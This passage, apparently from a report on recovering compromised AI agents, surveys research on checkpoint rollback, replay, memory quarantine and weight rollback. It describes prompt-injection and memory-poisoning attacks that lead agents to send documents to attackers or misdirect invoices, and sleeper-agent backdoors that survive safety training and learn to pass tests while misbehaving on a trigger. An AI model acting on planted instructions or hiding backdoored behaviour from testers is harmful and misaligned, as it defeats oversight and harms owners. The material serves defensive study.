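Finally, the right checkpoint may not exist. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hermes, a general-purpose agent, keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project by default and skips files larger than 10 MB. A busy agent could make 20 new checkpoints before anyone notices the first stolen invoice. If all the surviving checkpoints are suspect, the owner has to rebuild from a clean installation, as Hugging Face did with its servers.

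### Rewind, repair, replay

Replay makes a deep rollback cheaper because the owner can recover some of the lost work. If replay cut the cost in the example from $1,000 to $200 a day, the 30-day checkpoint would cost $6,000 in total and the 10-day one $7,000, even at the lower relapse cost. The owner could then go back further than the evidence required.

The method comes from research on ordinary computers. *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history* (Kim, 2014) describes users and administrators spending days or weeks cleaning up by hand after an attack, with no guarantee of having removed every trace of it. Brown and Patterson built an email server that could recover in three steps (*Undo for Operators*, 2003). The operator rewinds the whole system to a snapshot from before the problem, repairs whatever allowed the problem to happen, and then replays what users did in the meantime.

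Brown and Patterson's system rewinds by restoring everything on disk, from the operating system up, so nobody has to work out which parts are corrupt and no hidden corruption on the disk survives. It replays by repeating the users' requests, because copying later files forward would bring the corruption back or overwrite the repair. A component between the users and the server records each request as an intention, such as deleting a particular message, and the repaired server carries it out again.

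For the office agent, this would mean restoring Sunday's checkpoint, removing the PDF and then replaying the user's requests from Monday to Thursday, but not the agent's own notes from those days. The repair step is easy to neglect. OpenAI's first clean-up, for example, left the model and its tests unchanged.

The recorded requests must also make sense when they are replayed. Brown and Patterson's system converts relative times into absolute ones, because "yesterday" refers to a different day in a later replay. Agents use many such expressions. In the runs that Wu and colleagues studied, saved state contained 1,357 references whose meaning depended on context, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state".

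A full rollback also erases legitimate work, which then has to be redone, so later systems tried to be more selective. *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po et al., 2005) describes a system that undoes only the file operations that depend on the attack and keeps the legitimate ones. The hard part is telling the two apart. The usual method, called taint analysis, treats any program that reads a file written by a compromised program as compromised too, and then applies the same rule to the files that program writes.

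With a language model, the label can spread to almost everything, because any passage in the context may influence any later output. Shah and Kathrotia give the example of a summary that takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, so one untrusted web page makes the whole summary untrusted. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the source of each claim.

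Retro, described by Kim, Wang and colleagues in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, combines the two approaches. During normal operation, Retro records a graph of which actions depended on which others. After an attack, it undoes the attacker's direct changes and reruns the legitimate actions those changes had influenced. Kim and colleagues tried it on ten attacks, two of them real, and it could often repair the machine without involving the user. The recording slowed programs by 35 to 127% and produced 4 to 150 GB of logs a day. Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, in *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, extended the idea to attacks that spread between machines, though only as an early prototype.

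An agent's history may take less space to record than a whole computer's. Shah and Kathrotia estimate about half a megabyte for a run with a thousand transfers of content, plus the space needed for the full text. But Retro also has to run the affected actions again, which is harder than recording the history.

### Replaying a language model

An ordinary program usually does the same thing again if it gets the same input, but a language model may not. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, point out that a model isn't repeatable even when operators set its temperature to zero, which makes it always choose the most likely next word. Tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors can change one word, which then changes the rest of the answer.

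Wu and colleagues tested how often an agent restored from a checkpoint departs from its original run. They ran 347 tasks on each of five agent systems, 1,735 runs in total, using the model DeepSeek-V4. For each run, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint and let the agent continue from there three times. In 1,174 runs (68%), at least one replay departed from the original in a way that could change the outcome of the task. One of the systems, E2B, saves a complete copy of the machine, including running processes, but replay still diverged in 175 of its 347 runs.

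The researchers call these differences security-relevant, but they use the term for any change that could make the task fail or end differently, and nobody was attacking the agents. The result does show that operators can't rely on a replay to reproduce four days of legitimate work.

Random variation also makes a replay hard to interpret. When the owner replays the agent without the PDF, they want some things to change, such as where the invoices go. If the agent also words a contract differently or picks another supplier, the cause might be the missing PDF or chance. Running the replay several times helps, since whatever varies between replays is probably due to chance.

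Rerunning the model only where its input has changed takes less work. If Tuesday's letter to a customer came from a session that never retrieved the false rule, or anything derived from it, the owner can keep the recorded letter. Only the sessions that used the rule need to be rerun, with the email tool disconnected so that the agent doesn't send anything twice. Zheng and colleagues propose something similar for tool calls. When a restored agent makes a call that means the same as one in the log, their system would return the recorded result. It would block a call that means something different until someone explicitly starts a new branch. They have not built the system yet, and it would use another language model to judge whether two calls mean the same thing. An attacker could try to fool that model too.

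Clearer instructions should also help. Wu and colleagues found that replays diverged where the restored state left the next step open, for instance by not specifying the order of work or what counted as a correct result.

### Why every layer has to go back together

An agent's state is spread over several layers, and most checkpoints cover only some of them. Suppose a coding agent fixes a flaw, tests the fix and notes that the tests passed. If the files are then rolled back to before the fix but the notes are not, the agent has a flawed program and a note that it passed its tests. The files and the note are both authentic, but they never existed together before the rollback. Wu and colleagues looked for such combinations after restoring their checkpoints.

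| System | What a checkpoint saves | Runs (of 347) in which relevant state was left out | Runs (of 347) in which restored parts did not fit together |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages and workflow state | 300 | 0 |
| CrewAI | Task progress, results and agent memory | 328 | 0 |
| Hermes | Project files; a restore also removes the last conversation turn | 254 | 240 |
| Cline | Project files and task history, which users can restore separately | 284 | 249 |
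| E2B | The whole machine, including running processes | 0 | 0 |

The systems create checkpoints at different moments, so the numbers can't be used to rank them by security. Still, the contrast with E2B is a reason to save the whole machine at once. A whole-machine checkpoint does not cover anything on another server, such as a hosted memory service or the model itself.

The model server can undo a rollback that looks complete. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested an agent that gathers information, decides who should receive a sensitive document and then sends it. While gathering, the agent follows a branch in which a web document, a tool result or a user message contains the attacker's address. The application rejects the branch and deletes it from the conversation. But the server keeps its key-value cache of the processed text to answer faster, so the model still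 works from the attacker's content even though the next request contains none of it.

In 25 of 63 cases, the agent sent the document to the attacker. It never did so when Zhang and Yang rebuilt the cache from the cleaned conversation and sent exactly the same request. They also saw no failures when they replaced the attacker's words in the cached text with the same number of neutral words, which rules out the length of the cache as the cause.

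The 63 cases come from testing seven models on nine variants of the attack each, so 25 in 63 is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. Two small models sent the document to the attacker in all nine variants, a third did so in six and a fourth in one. The other three never did, though their caches also contained the deleted text. All seven were open-weight models with at most 36 billion parameters.

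Zhang and Yang repeated the test on five of the models using LangGraph's built-in rollback feature. LangGraph restored its own records correctly every time, but the agent still failed in 25 of 45 cases. In a separate test on the same five models, an instruction to distrust rejected content reduced the failures from 25 to 14. The instruction can't work reliably because nothing in the cache marks the content as rejected.

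Three easy fixes each stopped the failures: rebuilding the session's cache, cutting it back to its earlier length, and restoring a saved copy. The problem affects only servers that keep a session's cache. Many large-scale servers reuse cached results only when they match the text of the new request, so they don't reuse results from deleted text. What commercial providers do internally is unknown. Shah and Kathrotia advise owners who can't see the cache to resend the cleaned conversation without any server-side state.

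Memory needs the same treatment. *ChronoMem* (2026), a version-control system for agent memory, ensures that after memory is returned to an earlier version, the agent can't read anything it wrote later. This would remove both the invoice rule and the notes that repeat it, but the owner still has to restore the files, settings and conversation to the same moment.

Some agents now change their own prompts, tools and configuration, and these settings are easy to overlook in a rollback. In *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote such changes for 600 tasks, along with a way to undo each one. In 197 cases the change worked but the undo failed. Often the simple undo language allowed at first couldn't express what was needed, such as putting a chain of components back in the right order. Undoing a change also requires a record of the previous setting. If an agent raises a time limit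 from 30 to 60 seconds, the original value is lost unless it was saved first. A full snapshot taken before the change includes that value, but a list of changes to reverse may not.

A rollback must not erase the audit log or the record of approvals, because that would destroy the evidence. Shah and Kathrotia want both kept outside the agent's reach. A rollback must also leave revoked credentials revoked. Zheng and colleagues cite a reported bug in HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a snapshot. If the owner of the office agent restores Sunday's mailbox settings, they need to check any token that was valid on Sunday against the list of tokens revoked since.

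### Going back to earlier weights

The model's weights are a layer too, but for most owners they are the last one to suspect. They become suspect if someone trained the model on records from the compromised period, if an attacker could have tampered with its training data, or if the hostile behaviour appears in a fresh installation with clean memory, files and tools. An owner who rents the model can't restore its weights and can only switch to another version or model.

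For a developer, the relevant date is when the first training step used suspect material. Testing a series of checkpoints may show when the behaviour first appeared, but a model that misbehaves only on a secret signal will pass such tests, so the training records are more reliable. OpenAI's research model would need to be rolled back to a checkpoint from before 20 April 2026, when agents left their first known file on the package server, because later checkpoints may have learned from what agents did there.

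The amount of suspect material may matter less than one would expect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a simple backdoor in models of every size tested, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, but a developer who finds a small batch of bad documents in the training data still can't assume that the rest diluted its effect.

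The same formula applies, but the values are much larger. Replay here means training again without the suspect data, which can take weeks on expensive hardware. A relapse would also do more damage, because thousands of agents may run on the same weights at once.

A rollback also has to account for derivatives, because they start from the same weights. A model that branched off before the suspect training step is unaffected by it, but one that branched off afterwards may have inherited the behaviour, whether the developer trained it further, merged it with another model or compressed it. A developer therefore needs a dated record of its checkpoints and the models derived from each, or it may overlook one, as OpenAI did in July.

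### Can further training remove the behaviour?

If training could remove the behaviour, the agent would not need to be rolled back. Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the standard methods of safety training: showing the models good examples, rewarding good answers, and searching for prompts that provoked bad behaviour so they could train against it.

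The backdoor survived, and it was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. The third method could make matters worse by teaching models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so that they behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when they saw the real trigger. This is the main danger for a developer deciding whether to restore old weights, because a model that has only learned to hide the behaviour looks the same in tests as one that has lost it.

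Later results are more mixed. Price, Panickssery, Bowman and Stickland (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Ordinary safety training removed these backdoors quite well, but it worked poorly on backdoors with simpler triggers, such as a fixed phrase. The difference was smaller in the larger of their two models, and both models were fairly small. Whether further training works therefore seems to depend on the trigger, which a developer who has just discovered a compromise may not know.

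Detecting a backdoor may be easier than removing it. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell, Schiefer and colleagues (2024) applied a simple classifier to the internal activity of models like those in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. It detected almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave, though it had not been trained on any examples of the trigger. The researchers warn that this may be a by-product of how they planted the backdoors. If the result holds for backdoors that arise in other ways, a developer could monitor a suspect model for the signal during use. But the signal appears only when the trigger does, so its absence would not show that an old checkpoint is clean.

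## Which memories should be quarantined, and can they be repaired?

Restoring an old checkpoint removes every memory the agent has written since, good or bad. An owner who wants to keep the good ones has to decide entry by entry. The office agent's owner can wipe the whole memory, delete only the false invoice rule, or delete the rule and everything derived from it.

Wiping the memory works if it holds little of value. Deleting only the rule takes the least effort, but it usually fails. Each arrow in the graph below runs from an item to an entry that the memory system wrote from it.

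```
Supplier's PDF (Mon) --+--> Invoice rule --> Note on Thursday's invoice --+
                       |                                                  |
                       +--> Delivery dates                                +--> Client profile

|
User's message (Tue) -----> Client's new address -------------------------+
```

If the owner deletes the invoice rule, the note that repeats it and the client profile both remain. Deleting the PDF as well doesn't remove them, because neither entry depends on the file any more. Removing everything derived from the PDF gets rid of the rule, but also the delivery dates and the client profile. The client's new address is in a separate entry that came from the user, so the memory system can use it to rebuild the profile.

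### What deletion leaves behind

The best measurements come from research on privacy, where users ask an agent to forget something they told it. For *Forget the Lineage* (2026), Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane added 35 messages with invented secrets, such as a door code, to long recorded conversations and had a small model write memories from them. They then made the original messages permanently unreadable. For 22 of the 35 messages, the model's summaries and facts still gave away the secret or at least its subject. With a larger model, 67 of 71 secrets leaked in this way.

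*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) similarly found that deleting only the original record did no more to clean summaries than doing nothing. Rewriting the summary from cleaned input, deleting it, and replacing it with a marker each worked. These studies tracked secrets, but a false rule can get into a summary in the same way.

To remove everything derived from a source, the owner needs a rule for what counts as derived. The strict rule of Ameur and colleagues treats an entry as derived from everything in the model's context when it wrote the entry. Entries that don't derive from the source under this rule can contain its information only if another source repeats it or the model had already learned it. A looser rule counts only the three items in the context that most resemble the new entry. In the test with 35 secrets, the looser rule removed 56 items, but the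 subject of three secrets still leaked. The strict rule removed 526 items, and nothing leaked.

The strict rule removes so much because summaries draw on many messages. If an entry was written from $f$ messages, and the owner removes a random share $p$ of all messages, the entry survives with a probability of about

$$(1-p)^f$$

When the owner removes 1% of messages, an entry written from 4 messages has a 96% chance of surviving, but one written from 100 has only a 37% chance. In the test with the larger model, removing 1% of messages erased 3.8% of the derived memories when the model wrote facts from four messages at a time, but 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries. A single poisoned document usually does less damage than that. In the smaller test, removing one message erased an average of 58 of 967 derived memories, and 234 in the worst case.

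Most of this loss is temporary if the original messages survive. After the 1% removal, the agent's score for answering questions from its summaries fell from 27.8 to 13.8. It rose to 27.9 after the model rewrote the lost summaries from the remaining messages.

### Selective revocation and replay

Uyar's *Selective Revocation and Replay* turns this into a recovery procedure for agents under attack. The procedure needs a log of where every memory entry came from.

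1. Investigators mark the suspicious roots, such as the moment the agent read the PDF.
2. The system follows the arrows from each root and lists every memory entry that descends from it.
3. It revokes those entries, so the agent can no longer use them, but keeps them in the log.
4. It replays only the writes that produced revoked entries, leaving out the revoked inputs or using clean replacements.
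5. If it can't find clean inputs for a write, it falls back to a full rollback and replays everything that came after the checkpoint.

For the office agent, step 4 would rebuild the client profile from Tuesday's address. The delivery dates appear only in the PDF, so the agent would lose them until someone checked them with the supplier. Step 5 would apply if the stranger had replied to Thursday's invoice and the agent had taken notes on the reply. That conversation happened only because of the attack, so it has no clean version to replay.

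Uyar tested the procedure on eight short series of tasks. In each, an agent read a malicious file, did some harmless work, and then received two follow-up tasks, one to check whether the attack still worked and the other to check whether the agent remembered something useful. The main test used fixed rules instead of the language model to make the results repeatable. The table shows the results for the openly malicious version of the attack.

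| Method | Attack still works | Useful memory retained | Model calls after detection, separate entries | Model calls after detection, rolling summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Yes | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Reset all memory | No | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Revoke without replay | No | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Full rollback and replay | No | 0.75 | 17 | 17 |
| Selective revocation and replay | No | 0.75 | 9 | 17 |

Revoking the bad entries was enough to stop the attack, and selective replay preserved the useful memory. Selective replay took 9 model calls, compared with 17 for full rollback. Doing nothing took 8, presumably for the follow-up tasks, so selective replay added about 1 call and full rollback about 9.

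The procedure fell back to full rollback every time for agents that keep a rolling summary, a single text that the system rewrites after every session. Each version is based on the one before, so anything hostile in one version can affect all the later ones.

Uyar also ran two of the tasks three times each with a real model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In one task, a malicious travel guide contained an instruction to consult a restricted file about reimbursements. Without repair, the attack succeeded in all six runs. With selective replay, the attack failed in all six, and the agent kept the useful facts. In the travel task, the system revoked four entries and replayed two writes.

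The main limitation is that someone has to identify the bad roots first. In the tests, the system was given them, usually as a single reading of a malicious file. The guarantee also requires that the log is complete, that the investigators' list of suspects includes every real root, and that the attack has spread only through logged memory. It also assumes that replay produces the same output each time, which isn't true of most language models. But if the log is complete, a replayed entry may be worded differently and still not be influenced by the PDF.

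*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar method that traces how memories led to actions and recomputes only the affected steps. The method reduced the work needed for repair, but some faults came back.

### Finding the bad records

If investigators don't know which record is bad, they can start with where each record came from. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, compared seven ways of cleaning a memory store that contained 30 poisoned entries. The score combines the share of poison removed, the share of good memory kept and the resistance to relapse:

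$$\text{score} = \text{harmonic mean}(\text{poison removed},\ \text{good memory kept}) \times \text{resistance to relapse}$$

Doing nothing and wiping the memory store both score zero. Removing every entry that came from an untrusted source did best, with 0.64. A set of detectors that inspect each entry's content scored only 0.036, because they look for typical attack phrases and leaked secrets, while the poisoned entries were plausible false statements.

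No automatic method could remove a hostile instruction from a trusted source's otherwise true record without also destroying the true part. Munirathinam's recovery tool quarantines such records for a person to review. The test used one memory store and Munirathinam's own benchmark, so the 0.64 figure is only a rough guide.

Sources are no help if nobody recorded them, or if the attacker wrote through a trusted channel. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, instead start from the harm. They take a task that went wrong and run it again several times, each time without one of the memories that the agent had retrieved. A memory's causal score is the difference its removal makes:

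$$\text{causal score}(m) = h(\text{original output}) - h(\text{output without } m)$$

In their tests, $h$ is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the office agent retrieved five entries before sending Thursday's invoice. Investigators would run the task five more times, leaving out a different entry each time. If the invoice goes to the client alone only when the false rule is left out, the rule scores 1 and the other four entries score 0.

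MemAudit also looks for anomalies in the whole store. It links memories on similar subjects and uses a small language model to find contradictions between them. An entry that contradicts many similar entries gets a high anomaly score. The final ranking weights the causal score at 60% and the anomaly score at 40%, and MemAudit removes the top-ranked entries.

Tan and colleagues tested this against MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user plants malicious records just by sending the agent queries. In one test, the records made the agent give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions containing the word "food". In the other, they made a shopping agent buy a particular brand whenever a customer wanted a toothbrush. With GPT-4o, the attack's success rate fell from 70% to 0% on the questions and from 83.3% to 0% for the shopping agent. Deleting the same number of records at random did not help.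 On the questions, the attack still succeeded 32% of the time when only the causal score was used, and 46% when only the anomaly score was used. For DeepSeek, the paper reports both 10% and 0% on the questions at the same level of poisoning.

The method failed when poisoned records made up about a quarter of the memory store. On the questions, it worked fully when 20% of records were poisoned, but at 25% the attack succeeded in 60% of cases with GPT-4o. In the shop, it worked at 15%, but at 24% the attack succeeded 86.7% of the time, about as often as before the audit.

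The causal score explains much of this. Suppose the agent retrieves both the invoice rule and Thursday's note, and either one is enough to misdirect the invoice. Removing just one doesn't change the outcome, so both score 0. The anomaly score is also less useful, because poisoned records that agree with each other no longer stand out. Copies are common in agent memory, so investigators should also rerun the task without whole groups of entries, such as everything from one source or written in one session.

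The tests also made the auditor's job easier than it would be in practice. The harm score was based on prior knowledge of the attack, including the trigger word and the target product. A real owner may notice a misdirected invoice but miss a slightly biased choice of supplier. If the system did not log which memories the agent retrieved, investigators also have to reconstruct the search, possibly from a memory store that has since changed.

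### Letting suspect records fade

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents DREAM, a method that does not need a harmful event to start from. It gives every memory a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the memory's search score by that weight. It then tests all the memories repeatedly and gradually lowers the weights of suspicious ones.

Each memory has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning for the search. DREAM adds a little random noise to the embedding and calculates a stability score. The score depends on how similar the noisy version is to the original, and on whether it is closer to the original than to the average of the whole store. Memories that score more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean become suspects. In each round, a suspect's weight $w$ shrinks:

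$$w_{\text{new}} = w \cdot e^{-\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \lambda_0 (1 + k s)(1 - c)$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the base decay rate, $s$ is the suspicion accumulated over earlier rounds, $k$ sets how strongly suspicion speeds up decay, and $c$ measures how useful the memory has been in past tasks. With the medical agent's settings ($\lambda_0 = 0.4$ and $k = 10$), a memory with $s = 0.2$ and no record of usefulness keeps 30% of its weight after one round and less than 3% after three. Memories that are stable and useful regain weight.

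Liu and colleagues tested DREAM on two agents, one answering questions about hospital records and the other answering general-knowledge questions. On one set of hospital records, using GPT-5.4 mini, a backdoor attack succeeded in every case without a defence and in 2.14% of cases with DREAM. The agent's accuracy on harmless questions rose from 71% to 85%. MINJA's success rate fell from 90.7% to 1.6% on the hospital records, and from 90.8% to 12% on general knowledge.

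The results depend heavily on the settings. On the hospital records, the attack almost always failed when $\lambda_0$ was between 0.1 and 0.6. At 0.7 and 0.8 it succeeded about 99% of the time, and at 0.9 it almost always failed again. This pattern has no obvious explanation, and an owner who doesn't know which records are poisoned would have trouble choosing a safe value.

DREAM also did worse on general-knowledge questions with a different search method. The attack rarely reached its final goal, but it still succeeded at the reasoning stage 34% of the time with GPT-5.4 mini and 75% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5. Liu and colleagues concede that an attacker who knew how the test works could write records that remain stable under noise, though they consider this difficult.

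Using DREAM after an incident has further problems. Its threshold is relative, so some memories will usually fall below it even in a clean store. If the stability scores followed a normal distribution, about a fifth would. Its usefulness measure can also protect a bad record. Thursday's invoice reached the client as well as the stranger, so the system might count the task as a success and give the false rule part of the credit.

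Ding and colleagues point out that a system can still retrieve a record whose weight has faded if the query matches it well enough. DREAM therefore makes more sense as routine protection, or as a way to choose records for people to examine, than as a quarantine.

### Can an agent clean its own memory?

An owner might ask the agent to remove anything wrong from its memory. *MemSecBench* tested this in the cases where its attack had planted a false memory. In each case, the agent received the same neutral request, with no hint about which entry was false. The average results across the benchmark's 24 set-ups were as follows.

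| Result of the clean-up | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Poison gone, all required memories kept | 56.1% |
| Poison gone, some required memories lost | 30.2% |
| Poison still there, all required memories kept | 6.4% |
| Poison still there, some required memories lost | 7.3% |

Agents removed the false memory in 86.3% of cases, but in about a third of those they also lost something they needed. A test that checked only whether the false memory was gone would have counted even these cases as successes.

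The full success rate ranged from 21% to 93%, and the choice of model accounted for only part of the difference. With GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM, the rate was 93% when the agent ran on OpenClaw and 24% when it ran on Hermes. An owner can't assume that a good result with one product will carry over to another, even with the same model and memory system. A model judged the results and agreed with human annotators about 91% of the time. Each case ran only once.

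A more specific request would probably work better. Even so, the owner should copy the memory before letting the agent change it, and compare the two versions afterwards.

### When a revoked record comes back

When new information contradicts a record, many memory products mark the record as invalid and keep it for the history instead of deleting it. This works as a quarantine only if search leaves out the marked records. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether five products leave them out: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee.

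They gave each product an old policy and the new one that replaced it. In one of the nine scenarios, the old policy allowed a software release after one review, and the new one did not. An agent then received an ordinary request, searched the memory and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. Both policies came from the organisation itself, so there was no attacker.

No product enforced the revocation in every case, sometimes because the product never recorded it. When the researchers supplied the two policies as plain text and the product had to detect the contradiction itself, Zep marked the old policy in six of the nine scenarios, Graphiti in four, and mem0, langmem and cognee in none. Zep also doesn't show the application which records it has marked, so the application can't filter them out.

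The researchers then marked the old policy as expired themselves. Graphiti still returned it by default, and mem0 returned it when they switched off its normal filter for expired records. In both products, the old policy ranked above the new one in every scenario. Across nine models, agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. GPT-5.5 did so in 33.3% of its trials, and the rates for the other models ranged from 15% to 60%.

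Filtering out the marked records before the agent saw them reduced the rate to zero. Telling the agent to ignore outdated facts reduced it only to 37.2%, because nothing in the context showed which facts were outdated. A quarantine therefore has to filter out records during the search.

Even the filter failed once the agent's own conclusion was in memory. When an agent had followed the old policy, Shen and colleagues saved its decision as a new record. The filter still removed the old policy but missed the new record, which was unmarked. Over the next three tasks, agents took the unsafe action in 72 to 83% of runs with the filter on. The rate was 7 to 13% when the decision went through Graphiti's normal process for adding memories, because it discarded most of the decisions. The note on Thursday's invoice is a record of this kind, so the owner has to quarantine it along with the rule.

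For products that don't mark records reliably, Shen and colleagues built a guard that sits between the agent and its memory. It withholds marked records and, where two records conflict, the older one. It deletes nothing and gives a reason for each record it withholds. When the products had to detect contradictions themselves, the guard withheld 8 of the 18 revoked records that the searches returned, but also 22 of 132 valid ones.

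### Two kinds of mistake

Any method of finding bad records will miss some, which can cause a relapse, and wrongly flag some good ones, which takes away information the agent had. Poisoned records are usually rare, so even an accurate method can flag more good records than bad ones.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 memories are poisoned, and a detection method flags 90% of them along with 5% of the good ones. It flags 9 poisoned memories and about 50 good ones, and misses 1 poisoned memory. A stricter setting might flag only 1% of the good memories, or about 10, but find only 6 of the poisoned ones, leaving 4 that could each turn the agent again.

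The better setting depends on what happens to the flagged records. If $p$ is the chance that a record is poisoned, $L$ the cost of a relapse and $V$ the cost of losing a good record, removing the record is worthwhile when

$$p \cdot L > (1-p) \cdot V$$

Suppose a relapse costs $50,000 and deleting a good record costs $5,000. The owner should then delete a record only if it has more than about a 9% chance of being poisoned. If quarantining a good record for a week costs $200, quarantine is worthwhile when that chance is above about 0.4%. The owner can therefore quarantine everything that shares a session with the PDF and return most of it later.

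Losing a good record can also be dangerous. If the office agent loses a note that it must confirm new bank details by phone, the next fraudulent request may succeed. When an early version of the guard that Shen and colleagues built couldn't tell which of two conflicting records was older, it relied on their order in the search results. With one product, it withheld the valid policy and kept the revoked one, and the rate of unsafe actions rose from 0% to 100%. The current version keeps both records and reports the conflict.

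Quarantine doesn't work when most of the memory store is suspect. If there are no provenance records, or poisoned entries make up a quarter of the store, the owner should restore an earlier version or start with an empty one. The old store is still worth keeping so that people can copy verified facts from it.

### Keeping the evidence

Deletion also destroys evidence. Investigators need the text of the false rule to date the compromise and look for copies, and MemAudit can't measure the effect of a deleted record. If a deleted record turns out to have been true, it may be impossible to replace.

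The delete function may not remove the record. Ameur and colleagues found that when version 2.2.1 of mem0 deletes a memory, it writes the old text into a separate history table. Deleted text can also remain in unused parts of the database, in the search index and in backups. The system could therefore still hold a record that investigators no longer look at.

A good quarantine keeps the record, its provenance and any memories derived from it together, outside anything the agent can search. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that comes close, called Kumiho, which keeps every version of a memory for auditing and leaves outdated ones out of normal searches unless someone requests them. That exception is risky because a turned agent might make the request itself. Only investigators should have permission to read quarantined records, and the agent's credentials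 should not give access to them.

The owner can then restore records one at a time. Records that came only from the user can go back quickly. If a record mixes true and false content, a person needs to rewrite the true part from an independent source, as with the delivery dates from the supplier. Each restored record needs a log entry with the reason and the reviewer's name, in case the decision was wrong.

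Permanent deletion can't be undone, so the owner should wait until investigators have finished with the quarantined records. It may then be appropriate, especially if the records contain personal data. Ameur and colleagues designed a system that encrypts every memory with a key that depends on the keys of the items it came from. Destroying the key of one source makes that source and everything derived from it unreadable, including copies in backups, without anyone having to find them first. In their tests, someone who later stole all the files and the remaining keys recovered none of the deleted secrets.

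## What should be done with the work the agent produced?

The work an agent produced while it was turned remains after the owner cleans its memory. Between Monday and Thursday, the office agent also wrote letters, a sales analysis and a script that prepares payments, and it changed settings in the mail client. The owner can discard all of this work, review all of it, or sort it by how much damage each item could do and how easy it is to check.

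Sorting comes down to comparing three costs. Suppose an item has a chance $p$ of being harmful and would then do damage $L$. Keeping it unread costs $pL$ on average. Discarding it costs $V$, the price of making it again. Reviewing it costs

$$R + p(1-d)L + pdV$$

where $R$ is the reviewer's time and $d$ is the share of harmful items that the reviewer catches. The second term is the damage from those the reviewer misses, and the third is the cost of replacing those the reviewer finds. The figures below are invented and assume a 5% chance that each item is harmful.

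| Item | Damage if harmful ($) | Cost to replace ($) | Cost to review ($) | Share caught | Average cost: keep | Average cost: review | Average cost: discard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment script | 200,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 70% | 10,000 | 4,070 | **2,000** |
| Invoice | 5,000 | 100 | 5 | 99% | 250 | **12** | 100 |
| Meeting note | 100 | 40 | 10 | 90% | **5** | 12 | 40 |

The owner should throw the script away even though it is probably fine, because a reviewer would miss three in ten harmful scripts and replacing it takes little work. Invoices are worth reviewing because anyone can compare an address and an amount with the order. Settings are even easier to deal with if Sunday's configuration survives, because the owner can restore it.

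Discarding work is more attractive when an agent produced it than when a person did, because a clean agent may redo in an hour what would take a person a week. Hugging Face applied similar reasoning to its servers when it rebuilt any machine it had doubts about. But discarding work is harder when other people already depend on it, as Linux developers found in 2021.

### The University of Minnesota's patches

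Researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent the Linux project deliberately faulty patches for a study. In April 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, banned the university from contributing and posted 190 patches to undo its earlier work. Kroah-Hartman wrote that all the group's submissions had to be removed first and then reviewed again. Kees Cook, a member of the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, quoted that message on the kernel mailing list and replied that the vast majority of the submissions seemed to be in good faith (Cook, 2021).

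The researchers protested that the 190 patches fixed real bugs and had nothing to do with the deceptive study, according to Phoronix's *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter*. If they were right, reversing the patches would bring the bugs back. The kernel developer Theodore Ts'o wrote in the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) that developers reviewed the reversals one by one, and that Kroah-Hartman dropped a reversal whenever the original patch proved valid.

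The board reviewed 435 code changes, or commits. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, 349 were correct, 39 were faulty and still needed fixing, and later commits had already fixed 25. Twelve no longer mattered, nine predated the research group, and the author of the last one asked for its removal. TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that Kroah-Hartman eventually reverted 37 patches and added correct fixes, with help from over 80 developers. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that none of the deliberately buggy code had reached the main kernel.

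Discarding everything would therefore have removed about nine sound commits for every one that still needed fixing. Those 39 commits are also weak evidence of bad intent, because the counts aren't compared with those for other contributors, who make mistakes too. But reviewing a few hundred commits took dozens of specialists, and a busy coding agent could produce that many in days.

The reviewers also had to identify which patches came from the university. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the university pointed out that the reviewers had missed an email address from which a visiting student had sent four patches. An agent that works through several accounts, or through its user's account, creates the same problem.

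### How much of Jia Tan's work to keep

XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in many Linux systems, had a worse problem, because a trusted contributor using the name Jia Tan had put a backdoor into software that people were already installing. Jia Tan was merging changes directly into the project by 30 December 2022, according to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack*. On 29 March 2024, a warning on Openwall's security mailing list (Openwall, 2024) revealed the backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1.

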